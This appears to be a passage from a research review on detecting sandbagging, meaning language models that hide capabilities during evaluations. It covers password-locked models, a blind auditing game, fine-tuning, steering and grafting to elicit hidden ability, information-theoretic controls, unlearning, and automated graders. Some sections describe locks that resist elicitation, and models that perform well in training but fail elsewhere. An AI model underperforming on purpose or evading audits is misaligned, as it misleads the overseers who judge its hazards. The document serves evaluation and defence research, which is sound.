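Fine-tuning on one subject also unlocked others. The researchers sorted MMLU into four groups (science and maths, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else), then trained on 512 questions from one group and tested on the rest. The hidden ability mostly returned in the other groups, though by varying amounts, even when each group had its own password. One interpretation in the paper is that the model more naturally learns to give true answers in general than to give them only in biology.

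Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on correct examples usually unlocked the MMLU model, while putting correct examples in the prompt worked less reliably.

### The auditing game

In those experiments the researchers already knew which models were password-locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models and chose five evaluations. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. The other three were not sandbagging, though two of them had harmless oddities meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages mid-argument. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

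The testers first had 160 person-hours in which they could not train the models or use gradients. They read transcripts, tried 16 different system prompts (standing instructions placed before each question) and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. A classification counted as correct if they put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a locked model, or at 50% or less for an innocent one.

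| Model | True status | Suspicion before training | Suspicion after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked on cybersecurity puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The testers were right about one model before training and two after it. In the first phase, they said they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They most distrusted Yew, which was a copy of the small, innocent model they had been given for comparison, with extra layers added that did nothing. They expected a bigger model to do better and became suspicious when it didn't. Their percentages are probably more extreme than their actual beliefs, because the rules rewarded definite answers.

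Prompting caused much of the trouble. Cedar improved less under the 16 prompts than some innocent models did, and each model responded to different prompts, so the testers had no reliable standard of comparison. Nobody tried a gradient search for a prompt, so we can't tell from the game whether one would have worked better.

Training gave much clearer results than prompting. For each task, the testers chose a question that a Claude Opus model consistently answered correctly and the suspect model consistently got wrong. They then trained the suspect model on one transcript of Claude's correct answer, repeated up to 64 times.

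| Model and task | Locked | With the password | After one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, programming | 44% | 48% | 53% |
| Cedar, cybersecurity puzzles | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Cedar, noughts and crosses | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Oak, cybersecurity puzzles | 28% | 41% | 64% |

Every score after training exceeds the score with the password. A small part of the difference arises because the testers kept whichever saved version of the model did best on the evaluation itself. The noughts-and-crosses result is also less impressive than it looks, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

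The last row of the table shows a result from after the game. The testers ran out of time before they could train any model on the cybersecurity puzzles, so they never saw this result, which would probably have exposed Oak. It would also have misled them about how much the lock lowered Oak's score, since training raised the score by 36 points and the password raised it by only 13. Training improved some innocent models too. Baobab gained ten points on GPQA Diamond, and the testers continued to suspect it.

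### Training on the wrong task

The testers did try training Oak on other tasks, but this misled them. A demonstration of a reasoning puzzle or a programming problem did not raise Oak's cybersecurity score, so they lowered their suspicion from 93% to 49%. The same approach worked on Cedar. One worked answer to a GPQA Diamond question raised Cedar's score on the cybersecurity puzzles by 17 points and on noughts and crosses by 41.

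Cedar was locked on most tasks, so training on one of them weakened a behavior that also affected the others. Oak was locked only on the cybersecurity puzzles, so training on its other tasks had no such behavior to weaken. This explanation also fits the MMLU results, where all four subject groups were locked and training on any one of them improved performance on the rest.

For a hazard exam, an auditor can't safely replace virology questions with harmless ones for training. If a developer had locked only virology, training on bar exam questions might leave the virology score unchanged.

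Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests also failed. It brought refusals close to zero, but neither locked model improved on the evaluations, and most scores fell. Taylor and colleagues note that this method had worked in earlier studies, whose training examples were often much closer to the test questions.

### One demonstration or several hundred?

One demonstration unlocked Cedar and Oak, whereas the locked MMLU model needed hundreds. The content of the demonstrations may help explain the difference. Each MMLU demonstration contained a question and the correct option, with no reasoning, while each one in the auditing game was a full transcript, with every step of the reasoning or every command the model typed.

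The planet question can be written as either kind. The short version gives the question, the four options and the answer "B". A worked version might follow the options with: "Mercury orbits about 58 million kilometres from the Sun and Venus about 108 million. Earth and Mars are farther out. Mercury is the closest, so the answer is B."

A model can fit the short version by learning to answer B every time. With five or ten questions, it can still memorise the letters. Answering the questions properly becomes the easier way to lower the loss only when there are a few hundred of them. The worked version rules out most of these shortcuts at once, because the model has to make a paragraph of competent reasoning more probable.

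The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to be the obstacle. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam, but the models reasoned in writing before choosing, and one worked answer raised Cedar's score from 37% to 54%.

The two studies also differed in other ways, however. Cedar has ten times as many parameters as the MMLU model, and a different team locked it in a different way. Greenblatt and colleagues also made the training steps ten times smaller on MMLU than on their other tasks, which may account for part of the extra data the MMLU model needed. Training one locked model on the same questions twice, once with bare letters and once with worked answers, would settle the matter, but neither study did this.

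If worked answers are as effective as they appear, an auditor with a short exam could ask experts to write out the reasoning for five or ten questions and keep the rest for the test. But worked answers to questions about dangerous pathogens are more sensitive than a list of answer letters, so the auditor has to guard them. Taylor and colleagues also point out that models that reason at length develop their own style, and training on someone else's reasoning could disrupt it. The trained model might then score below its real ability.

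### Steering, grafting and WMDP

A third option is steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on locked models, some of which hid their knowledge of WMDP questions. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Linh Le, Hong Kiat Tan and David Williams-King, August 2026), the earlier study found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks, and *The Elicitation Game* recommended it.

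Le and colleagues thought that the earlier attempt had used the wrong kind of steering. At each layer of a model, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, *h*. They recorded this list while a model was answering honestly and while it was sandbagging, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, *v*, scaled to length 1. They then replaced *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*

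The middle term removes the current value along that direction, and the last term adds *t*\*, the average value from the honest runs. The rest of the activity stays the same.

In one small model, the value along this direction was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers raised the value between these two points, the exam score stayed low until about +30, then rose steeply. Steering that adds a fixed amount may leave the value below that threshold and appear to do nothing. Setting the value to zero often failed for the same reason.

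They measured success as the share of the hidden score that came back:

recovery = (score after − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 90% with the password and 82% after the intervention, the recovery is 72/80, or 90%. A recovery above 100% means the model scored higher after the intervention than with the password.

| Locked models | Questions | Grafting | Fine-tuning |
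|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | School science | 94–101% | 90–103% |
| Small model, 1.5 billion parameters | WMDP biology | 102% | similar |
| Larger model, 14 billion parameters | WMDP biology | 97% | similar |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, from *The Elicitation Game* | WMDP | 99% | not given |
| Gemma 2 9B, from *The Elicitation Game* | WMDP | 44% | not given |

Adding random noise to the weights, a method that earlier researchers had proposed, recovered at most 3% on the eleven models.

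Grafting makes the same change for every question and doesn't use the answer key, so a developer would find it hard to argue that the auditor had taught the model the answers. But it needs examples of the model behaving honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging runs were enough, though the researchers got the honest runs with the password, which an auditor doesn't have. When they didn't use the password at all, recovery on the hazardous questions fell to about 28%.

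Borrowing honest examples from a model that was simply told to fail doesn't work either. The direction for models told to sandbag was almost unrelated to the direction for models trained to sandbag, and applying it to the trained models recovered none of their hidden performance.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) concedes that its own similar edits require access to the weights, and that anyone with that access can already bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning.

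Fine-tuning and prompt search may still work well together. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared four models' internal activity when prompted for correct and for wrong answers to MMLU questions. They then switched off the components whose connections had changed most. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random components, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the prompt asked for correct answers. They report that the same information also improved existing fine-tuning methods.

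### Locks that fine-tuning doesn't open

The strongest evidence against relying on fine-tuning also comes from Le and colleagues. They rebuilt a harder kind of password lock from *The Elicitation Game*, reinforced with circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden score. A trained soft prompt recovered at most 2%, and grafting left the model slightly worse. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four points of its original level when given the password.

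This is one of the few direct comparisons between fine-tuning and a gradient search on the same locked model, and both methods failed. Fine-tuning might have done better with longer training or worked answers. But an auditor who saw such a small improvement and didn't know about the lock could easily have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

The marking method also affects the measured recovery. On the original study's own version of the reinforced model, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the hidden score when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery in coherent answers was only 35%. An auditor who marks a fine-tuned or edited model by letter probabilities should also read some of its written answers.

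Most of the locks in these experiments were probably easier to remove than concealment that arises in other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their locks depended on a simple condition, while a real model might hide an ability for reasons that vary with the context. They had also trained the models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover. And they did not try to imitate a developer who expects fine-tuning and prepares the model to resist it.

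The toy task gives a rough idea of how much the method of locking matters. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some models with the lock from the start and added it to others afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. All of the models were eventually unlocked, but they had only 18 million parameters.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might perform well whenever it seemed to be in training, so that training had nothing to correct, and still fail elsewhere. No password-locked model in these studies was built to do this.

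Le and colleagues produced slightly more natural sandbagging by rewarding models for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, without a password or any examples to copy. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the hidden score on three such models. In a variant where the model wrote out its answers, grafting failed on three of four attempts unless it also damaged the model's fluency. Le and colleagues did not report how well fine-tuning worked on these models.

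### Which to try first

It makes sense to start with fine-tuning because it takes fewer resources and has worked more often. Suppose the held-out score barely changes after training on a few hundred questions with their correct answers, and barely changes again after training on some worked answers. That is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than any number of failed prompts, although the reinforced lock shows that it isn't proof.

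If fine-tuning raises the score, the auditor may not need a prompt search for a model that users can fine-tune themselves. But if users can only prompt the model, the auditor still needs to run a prompt search on the original weights.

The fine-tuned score gives the prompt search a target. Suppose the original model scores 30% on the held-out questions and the fine-tuned copy scores 80%. If the search finds a prompt that raises the original model's score to 80%, and that prompt is too short to contain the answers, then the original model already had the ability. If the best prompt found raises the score only to 45%, either the search missed a better prompt or fine-tuning added something that no prompt could have brought out.

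## Does a higher score after training reveal old knowledge or add new knowledge?

If fine-tuning raises a model's held-out score from 30% to 80%, the training may have uncovered knowledge the model already had. It may instead have taught the model new facts that also help with the held-out questions. Or it may only have taught the model how to take the exam, for example to end each reply with a single letter. All three can happen at once, so the auditor has to estimate how much each contributed.

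Roger (2023) argues that it hardly matters whether training reveals old knowledge or adds new knowledge. The argument works well for open models, which anyone can fine-tune. The difference matters more if users can only send prompts, or if the auditor suspects the developer of hiding something.

### Why innocent models improved

In the auditing game, the testers trained each model on a single demonstration, partly because they expected this to improve innocent models less. But the small Llama model they used for comparison, which they knew was innocent, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles after training on one solved puzzle. Taylor and colleagues report that it also gained 10 points when trained on one programming transcript instead.

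Programming transcripts contain no answers to reasoning puzzles, so a model that solves more puzzles after training on them must have learned something general, perhaps to work more carefully or to format its answers as the marking software expects. It probably had the ability to solve the extra puzzles before the training, though nobody had hidden that ability. Showing that an ability is old therefore doesn't show that anyone concealed it.

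Training on noughts and crosses is closer to teaching, because a model could win by copying the demonstration. Most models trained on it ended up near 100%, whether or not they had been sandbagging.

Both effects may help to explain why training raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity puzzles by 23 points more than the password did.

### The information argument

A four-option answer carries at most 2 bits of information, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of four letters. The answers to 300 questions therefore carry at most 600 bits, or 75 bytes. That is about one line of plain text, far too little to teach a model virology.

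Suppose that training on those 300 answers raises the held-out score from 25% to 80%. The new score implies that the model can answer about 73% of the held-out questions without guessing. If those questions are a fair sample of 10,000 that experts could have asked about the subject, the model can answer roughly 7,300 of the 10,000 without guessing. Those answers amount to about 14,700 bits of information. The training answers could have supplied only a small part of that, so most of the knowledge was probably in the model before this training.

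The argument depends on the questions the auditor could have asked, as well as the ones in the exam. On a test of 200 held-out questions, the answers the model knows amount to only about 290 bits, so counting bits alone wouldn't rule out the training answers as their source. The training answers are an unlikely source because answers to unrelated questions contain no information about each other; for example, learning that Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun doesn't help anyone count the sides of a hexagon.

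Donoway, Joren and colleagues, including Roger, turn this idea into a measurement in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). They imagine a sender who has the answer key and a receiver who has only the questions, each with an identical copy of the model. The sender transmits one answer at a time, and both then train their copies on it in the same way. The better the model already predicts an answer, the fewer bits the sender needs to transmit it.

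The excess description length, or EDL, is the total cost of sending the answers minus what it would cost to send the same number of new answers using the trained model:

EDL = Σ *ℓ*ᵢ − *n* × *L*

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the loss on question *i* just before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of training questions, and *L* is the average held-out loss after training. All the losses are in bits. (A loss in natural logarithms, as in earlier sections, converts to bits when divided by 0.693, so blind guessing among four options costs 1.39/0.693, or 2 bits.)

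Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per question and finish at 0.5 bits after training on 300 questions. The first model's loss falls steadily over the first 20 questions and then stays level. Its answers take 165 bits to send, and subtracting 300 × 0.5 = 150 bits leaves an EDL of 15 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 300 questions. Its answers take 375 bits, which gives an EDL of 225 bits. The first model absorbed so little from the training that it probably had the ability beforehand.

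Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per question to keep falling as the training set grows if training uncovers an ability the model already had. If training teaches a new ability, EDL per question may rise at first, because the model has to learn many separate pieces of knowledge before it can answer new questions.

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that uncovering an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. Often a few bits from a single example were enough. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Donoway and colleagues also mention an experiment in which models first learned a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation. The target task then took 10 to 100 times less information, as expected if the models already had most of the ability.

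### How a single example can do so much

A few bits of information can make a large difference if the model only has to choose between responses it can already produce. In an illustration from Donoway and colleagues, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One sample answer shows it which kind of reply the examiner wants. A password-locked model may face a similar choice between answering properly and imitating a weaker model, and a single good answer could show it which to do.

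On average, a label can't convey more information about the underlying rule than the label itself contains, although Donoway and colleagues write that it can. But a single answer does carry more than 2 bits when the model thought it very unlikely. If a locked model gives the right letter a probability of 1%, seeing that letter provides about 6.6 bits.

### Where the argument can mislead

Exam questions often share facts. For example, a training question might be "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and a held-out question might be "Which planet has the shortest year?" The answer to both is Mercury, so a model that learned the first answer could guess the second. The auditor can check for this by comparing the score gain on held-out questions that resemble the training questions with the gain on those that don't. If the gains are equal, shared facts probably explain little of the rise.

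The model can also learn from the question text. Some fine-tuning software trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. If 300 questions have 100 tokens each and a token carries about 3 bits, the questions contain about 90,000 bits, or 150 times as much as the answers. The auditor should compute the loss on the answers alone. Even then, the 600-bit limit counts only the answers, not anything the model learns from the questions during training.

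Worked answers also weaken the argument, because a page of reasoning can contain several hundred bits, so ten worked answers may hold more information than 300 answer letters. They still can't contain much of a subject, but the auditor should check whether they include facts that the held-out questions test.

Some short rules raise a score without adding any knowledge of the subject. "Choose the longest option" takes only a few bits to convey, and it scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. A model that knew no biology could therefore rise from 25% to 46% on that part by learning only this rule.

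Learning the format can have a similar effect. Suppose a model works out the right answer to 60% of the questions but scores only 40% because the marking software can't read a third of its replies. A little training on how to end a reply would raise the score to 60%. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the part of the reply that contains the answer, because models pick up a format quickly, which can look like an ability returning quickly.

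### Controls

An auditor can separate these effects by training several copies of the model on different questions and doing the same with a comparison model. The comparison model should be about equally able in general but known to lack the hazardous knowledge. In this invented example, the auditor marks every copy on the same held-out virology questions:

| Training | Suspect model | Comparison model |
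|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 300 law questions in the same format | 36% | 35% |
| 300 virology questions | 78% | 41% |

Law questions can teach the format but not virology, so the format accounts for about 5 or 6 points. Virology questions raise the comparison model's score by a further 6 points. That model had no hidden knowledge, so 6 points is roughly what 300 virology answers can teach. The suspect model scores 42 points higher after virology training than after law training. New facts might explain 6 of those points, and the other 36 probably come from old knowledge.

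If a lock covered law as well as virology, the law questions might unlock both, as happened with some locked models in the previous section. The suspect model's score in the second row would then be much higher than the comparison model's, and that gap would itself be a reason for suspicion.

Suitable comparison models are hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues released models trained with and without hazardous biology, but at 6.9 billion parameters these are far smaller than leading models. A larger model would probably learn more from the same 300 questions, so comparing it with a small one could wrongly suggest that it already had the hazardous knowledge.

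The auditor can also use a subject that the suspect model can't know, such as events after its training ended. Training on half of those questions should hardly help with the other half. Any large gain must come from the format, from shortcuts or from facts the questions share. Another check is to shuffle the answer key before training, so that the answers no longer match the questions. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell almost to zero in tests of this kind.

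O'Brien and colleagues gave two of their models extra multiple-choice practice, which also controlled for familiarity with the format. After the practice, the filtered model still scored almost ten points below the ordinary one, so its low score didn't come from being less used to the format.

### Limiting how much may change

An auditor can limit how many of the model's parameters change in training instead of limiting the training answers. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) trained only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

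At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, so they can't store much new knowledge. But part of the score difference that training them recovered may come from learning the answer format, since a model without fine-tuning often doesn't answer in the expected way.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to auditing. Developers often fine-tune a model by attaching a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and training only those. Kane and colleagues train a random fraction of the adapter on examples of some bad behaviour, usually for 100 steps. They then score how strongly the model shows that behaviour on new prompts, and divide this by the score after training the whole adapter. If the model already has a hidden tendency to behave that way, training a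 small fraction should be enough to bring it out.

In one study, researchers built five small models that behaved badly only when told that nobody would review their replies. One validated users' faulty reasoning, and another failed to mention obvious risks. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but limited training could. For most of the behaviours, the difference between the model and its control was largest when training could change 3–10% of the parameters. When it could change too few, neither learned anything, and when it could change too many, both learned the behaviour.

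The method also worked on tendencies nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter, the model reached 64% of its full-training score for the false claims and 0% for the other two behaviours. Across all their experiments, the useful fractions of the adapter ranged from about 3% to 25%.

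Kane and colleagues tested behaviours rather than exam knowledge. Their models could already produce the behaviours they were slow to learn. In one test, Google's Gemma 3 27B needed 5% of the adapter to learn to express distress, which it was already inclined to do in long conversations, but at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek. A hazard auditor therefore can't conclude from slow learning that an ability is missing.

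They also report no rates of false alarms or missed cases, and did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method doesn't identify what triggers the behaviour. An auditor could try it on exam questions, using the same controls as for ordinary fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Unlearning

Some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model after training it. If a later intervention raises the score again, the developer may have unintentionally hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Taylor and colleagues list shallow unlearning as one way a developer could accidentally make a model sandbag.

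Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested three unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training, so that the model's loss on the unwanted material goes up.
- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** treats the unwanted material as examples of bad answers.
- **Representation misdirection (RMU)**, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, disrupts the model's internal activity when the topic comes up.

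All three brought Llama 3 8B Instruct's score close to chance. Pan and Wang then asked the model follow-up questions without further training. In one test, they asked it to reconsider its answer. In another, they told it when its first answer was wrong and made it choose from the other three options.

| Version of the model | First answer | After reconsidering | Second choice from three options |
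|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 66% | 49% |
| Gradient ascent | 25% | 41% | 68% |
| NPO | 25% | 48% | 60% |
| RMU | 27% | 27% | 37% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 33% |

The last column covers only the questions that each version got wrong on its first attempt. The original model missed the hard ones, so its score is fairly low. The gradient ascent version missed easy and hard questions alike, and it got 68% of them right on the second attempt. After correcting for guesses among three options, this means it knew about 51% of the answers. The same correction, applied to the original model's first answers, gives 56%. Gradient ascent seems to have removed very little knowledge, even though it pushed the score down to chance.

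Pan and Wang never gave the model any of the right answers, so the higher scores must reflect something it already had. Some of that could be skill at picking the right option without knowledge of the biology, since many WMDP questions have shortcuts. Three of the unlearned models in the study scored exactly 24.90% on their first answers, which might happen if each kept giving the same letter.

RMU held up better, but that doesn't prove it erased the knowledge. When told an answer was wrong, the RMU version changed it only 18% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original model. Pan and Wang call this rigidity. When they forced the RMU version to choose again, it did only slightly better than chance, so the knowledge was at least harder to reach.

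Further training can also bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Pan and Wang cite earlier studies in which training on a small amount of the removed material restored the knowledge, and others in which related text did. In one study, even harmless text on unrelated subjects restored some of it. If the new training text doesn't contain the missing facts, they must still have been in the model.

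### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning the knowledge in the first place by filtering its training documents. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents and had no noticeable effect on the model's general abilities. They compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones protected after training by circuit-breaking, which also reinforced the hard lock in the previous section.

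They then trained both kinds of model further on Wikipedia articles. The circuit-breaking defence quickly stopped working and those models' biology scores rose, but the filtered models' scores did not. The articles weren't chosen for biology, so the most likely explanation is that circuit-breaking had hidden the knowledge and that the filtered models had never learned it.

The filtered models also resisted training on the kind of text that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 305 million tokens of scientific writing on hazardous topics for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. This result supports the information argument. If a model can't easily learn the subject from hundreds of millions of tokens, it is very unlikely to learn it from 300 answer letters, although the comparison is rough because the two kinds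 of training differ.

But two of their experiments show how a model can seem to recover knowledge it never had. In the first, they used gradients to find changes to the filtered models' internal activity that improved the models' answers to 32 questions. The changes also worked surprisingly well on other multiple-choice questions, but not with cloze marking, where the model can't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had become better at multiple-choice questions in general. An auditor who used only the multiple-choice score could have accused an honest developer of hiding knowledge that the model didn't have.

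In the second, they trained models on biology texts that another language model had rewritten to be wrong. They expected this to make the filtered models even less knowledgeable, but it often raised the models' scores. False statements shouldn't teach correct facts, and O'Brien and colleagues think the texts instead made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit shortcuts in the exam.

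Filtered models can also still use facts that someone gives them or that they find through web search. They did well on a separate set of 1,000 questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit-breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with such a passage.

An auditor can use these results to test a developer's claim that a low virology score comes from filtered data. The auditor can train a copy of the model on harmless text, then score it on both multiple-choice and cloze questions. If neither score changes, the result is consistent with the developer's claim but doesn't prove it, since some methods of suppressing knowledge also withstand training. If both scores rise sharply after a short run on encyclopaedia articles, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already, whether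 or not the developer knew.

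## What can an auditor do when nobody has the answer key?

Roger's main doubt in 2023 was about the hardest tasks, where an auditor may recognise a good answer but be unable to write one. For example, nobody may know the fastest way to write a certain program, but anyone can time two versions to see which is faster. An auditor in this position can't use fine-tuning on correct answers or the gradient search, at least in the forms described so far.

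### Rewarding good attempts

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to mark answers. The model writes its own attempts, a person or program marks them, and training makes the attempts with high marks more likely. In the simplest version, the computer decides how to change the weights by averaging this quantity over the attempts:

*r*(*y*) × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *q*)

Here *y* is the model's answer to question *q*, and *r*(*y*) is the mark it received. The second part is the direction in weight space that would make that answer more likely. If every attempt scores zero, the average is zero and the weights don't change, which is Roger's objection in mathematical form.

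A good attempt can take a very long time to appear. If one attempt in 20 is good, 640 attempts should include about 32 good ones. If one in a million is good, 32,000 attempts have only a 3% chance of including any.

Roger tried reinforcement learning on his locked addition models, which ignored every number after the sixth unless the prompt contained the password. He trained four small Pythia models on short sums with correct working, then rewarded right answers to sums of all lengths, without the password. Accuracy on the long sums barely rose in any of the four. The two larger models also lost skill that the password had previously brought out, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Roger thought more training time and expertise might have solved this task, but he was confident that somebody could build a similar one on which reinforcement learning would fail.

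He got the opposite result on an easier task, writing product reviews to get the highest possible rating from a small scoring model. Models that had learned only from reviews of three stars or fewer still came to write five-star reviews, since praise is easy to produce by chance.

Greenblatt and colleagues had more success in 2024 with expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing programs and explaining mistakes in code, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. It worked less well on maths when the locked model imitated Pythia 1B, which is very bad at maths. It failed when the locked model had learned to imitate random text.

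The difference between the two studies probably depends on whether the model ever produces a good answer. Roger's models had learned one specific mistake and rarely departed from it, so there was almost nothing to reward. A model that imitates a poor programmer will occasionally write a program that works, and training can reinforce that.

A model that sandbags for its own reasons might behave more like Roger's. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they had trained their weak models to imitate the strong ones, which left some good answers to reward, whereas a real model might never produce any. An auditor can improve the odds by first training the model on a few mediocre answers, which are much easier to find than excellent ones. In their experiments, this often led to high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

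In both studies, the researchers could also reliably mark the tasks that mattered. A program either passes or fails its test cases, and they marked explanations by comparing them with a reference. In that sense they still had an answer key, but they used it only to mark attempts.

### A scoring model in place of the key

A plan for a laboratory experiment has no test cases. Many plans could work, and trying one may take weeks. The auditor can ask experts to mark a few hundred plans and train a scoring model to predict their marks, or have an ordinary language model mark plans using a rubric. The auditor can then use reinforcement learning or a prompt search to find whatever raises the score, as the 2023 commenter proposed.

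The weakness is that training raises the score whether or not the answers improve. Roger's review writers often ended up writing generic phrases such as "excellent product", which got full marks but would be useless to a shopper. When Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded programs based on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings, the locked models learned slightly faster at first, but their programs eventually got worse because the highest-rated ones weren't always correct.

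Scoring errors do the most damage when good answers are rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task, ten are good, and the scoring model misjudges 4% of both the good and the bad answers. It will pass nine or ten of the good answers, but also about 40 of the 990 bad ones. About four-fifths of the rewarded answers are bad, so the training mostly teaches the model to make mistakes that the scoring model doesn't detect. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were good, about 96% of the answers the same scoring model passed would be good.

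An auditor should therefore not report the score that the training was maximising. Instead, experts who didn't help build the scoring model can mark a sample of the final answers, mixed with answers from before the training, without being told which are which.

### How well do models mark open answers?

A rubric for a plan to bake bread might check whether the plan gives a rising time, explains how to tell when the dough is ready, and states an oven temperature. A plan that puts baking before rising could still meet all three criteria. The RAND report *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the sequence of steps as one of the difficulties in designing rubrics.

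Researchers asked 11 models biology questions and had them write instructions for common laboratory techniques, then used a language model to grade the answers. In their preliminary findings, this grader performed on par with human experts using the same rubrics, but they wrote that only a more rigorous study could establish how accurate it was.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) supplied some of that evidence in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. They tested newer graders on 48 answers from the earlier work. Three biologists with doctorates had marked each answer, and the researchers compared the graders' marks with the biologists' average. Each question had its own rubric of one to 22 items. The graders either applied the whole rubric at once or marked one item at a time. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the marking scale.

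| Grader | Whole rubric | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| People without expertise | 18.7% | not tested |

An error of 12% means that on a ten-point question, GPT-4.1's mark was typically about 1.2 points away from the biologists' mark. The non-experts were three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology. GPT-4.1's marks were closer to the experts' than theirs were, but the difference wasn't significant once Dev and colleagues controlled for who was marking. GPT-4.1 was more than a thousand times cheaper, though. Splitting the rubric into items seemed to help the small models but not the large ones, although with only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance.

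More elaborate instructions could make grading less accurate. On a separate set of answers to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was about 10% with the original rubric and 44% with a longer version that a language model had rewritten to be clearer.

All 48 biology answers came from Mistral 7B, a small model. An auditor looking for a hidden ability needs the grader to distinguish a good answer from an excellent one, or from one that would be excellent except for a single fatal error. Weak answers may give the grader little practice at making either distinction.

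Graders seem to have improved since, at least outside biology. In *MKA* (2026), a test of long professional tasks, an automated grader agreed with a human expert's pass-or-fail verdict on 96.2% of criteria, while two humans agreed on 99.8%. But if a plan has 20 criteria and the disagreements are independent, the grader will match the human on all 20 only 46% of the time. These disagreements have little effect on an average score, but they matter a great deal if one missing step would ruin the experiment.

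Other results are less encouraging. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had models mark long research answers and compared their verdicts with people's. It measured agreement on a scale that weights passes and fails equally and reaches 1 when every verdict matches. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.76, at least 0.12 below the best agreement between people. Allowing partial credit cut agreement to between 0.53 and 0.57. The tasks and measures differ, so these scores can't be compared with the 96.2%, but they suggest that clear criteria matter as much as the choice of marking model.

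Agreement between two grader models is weaker evidence than agreement with experts. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) gives models 149 tasks in which they extend or change a published laboratory protocol, and it found no significant difference between the scores from two grader models. But two models that learned from similar text could easily share a misconception about biology. *LabCompiler* (2026) used a better check, in which two blinded experts with three to five years of relevant experience independently marked a sample of answers using the same rubric as the grader models.

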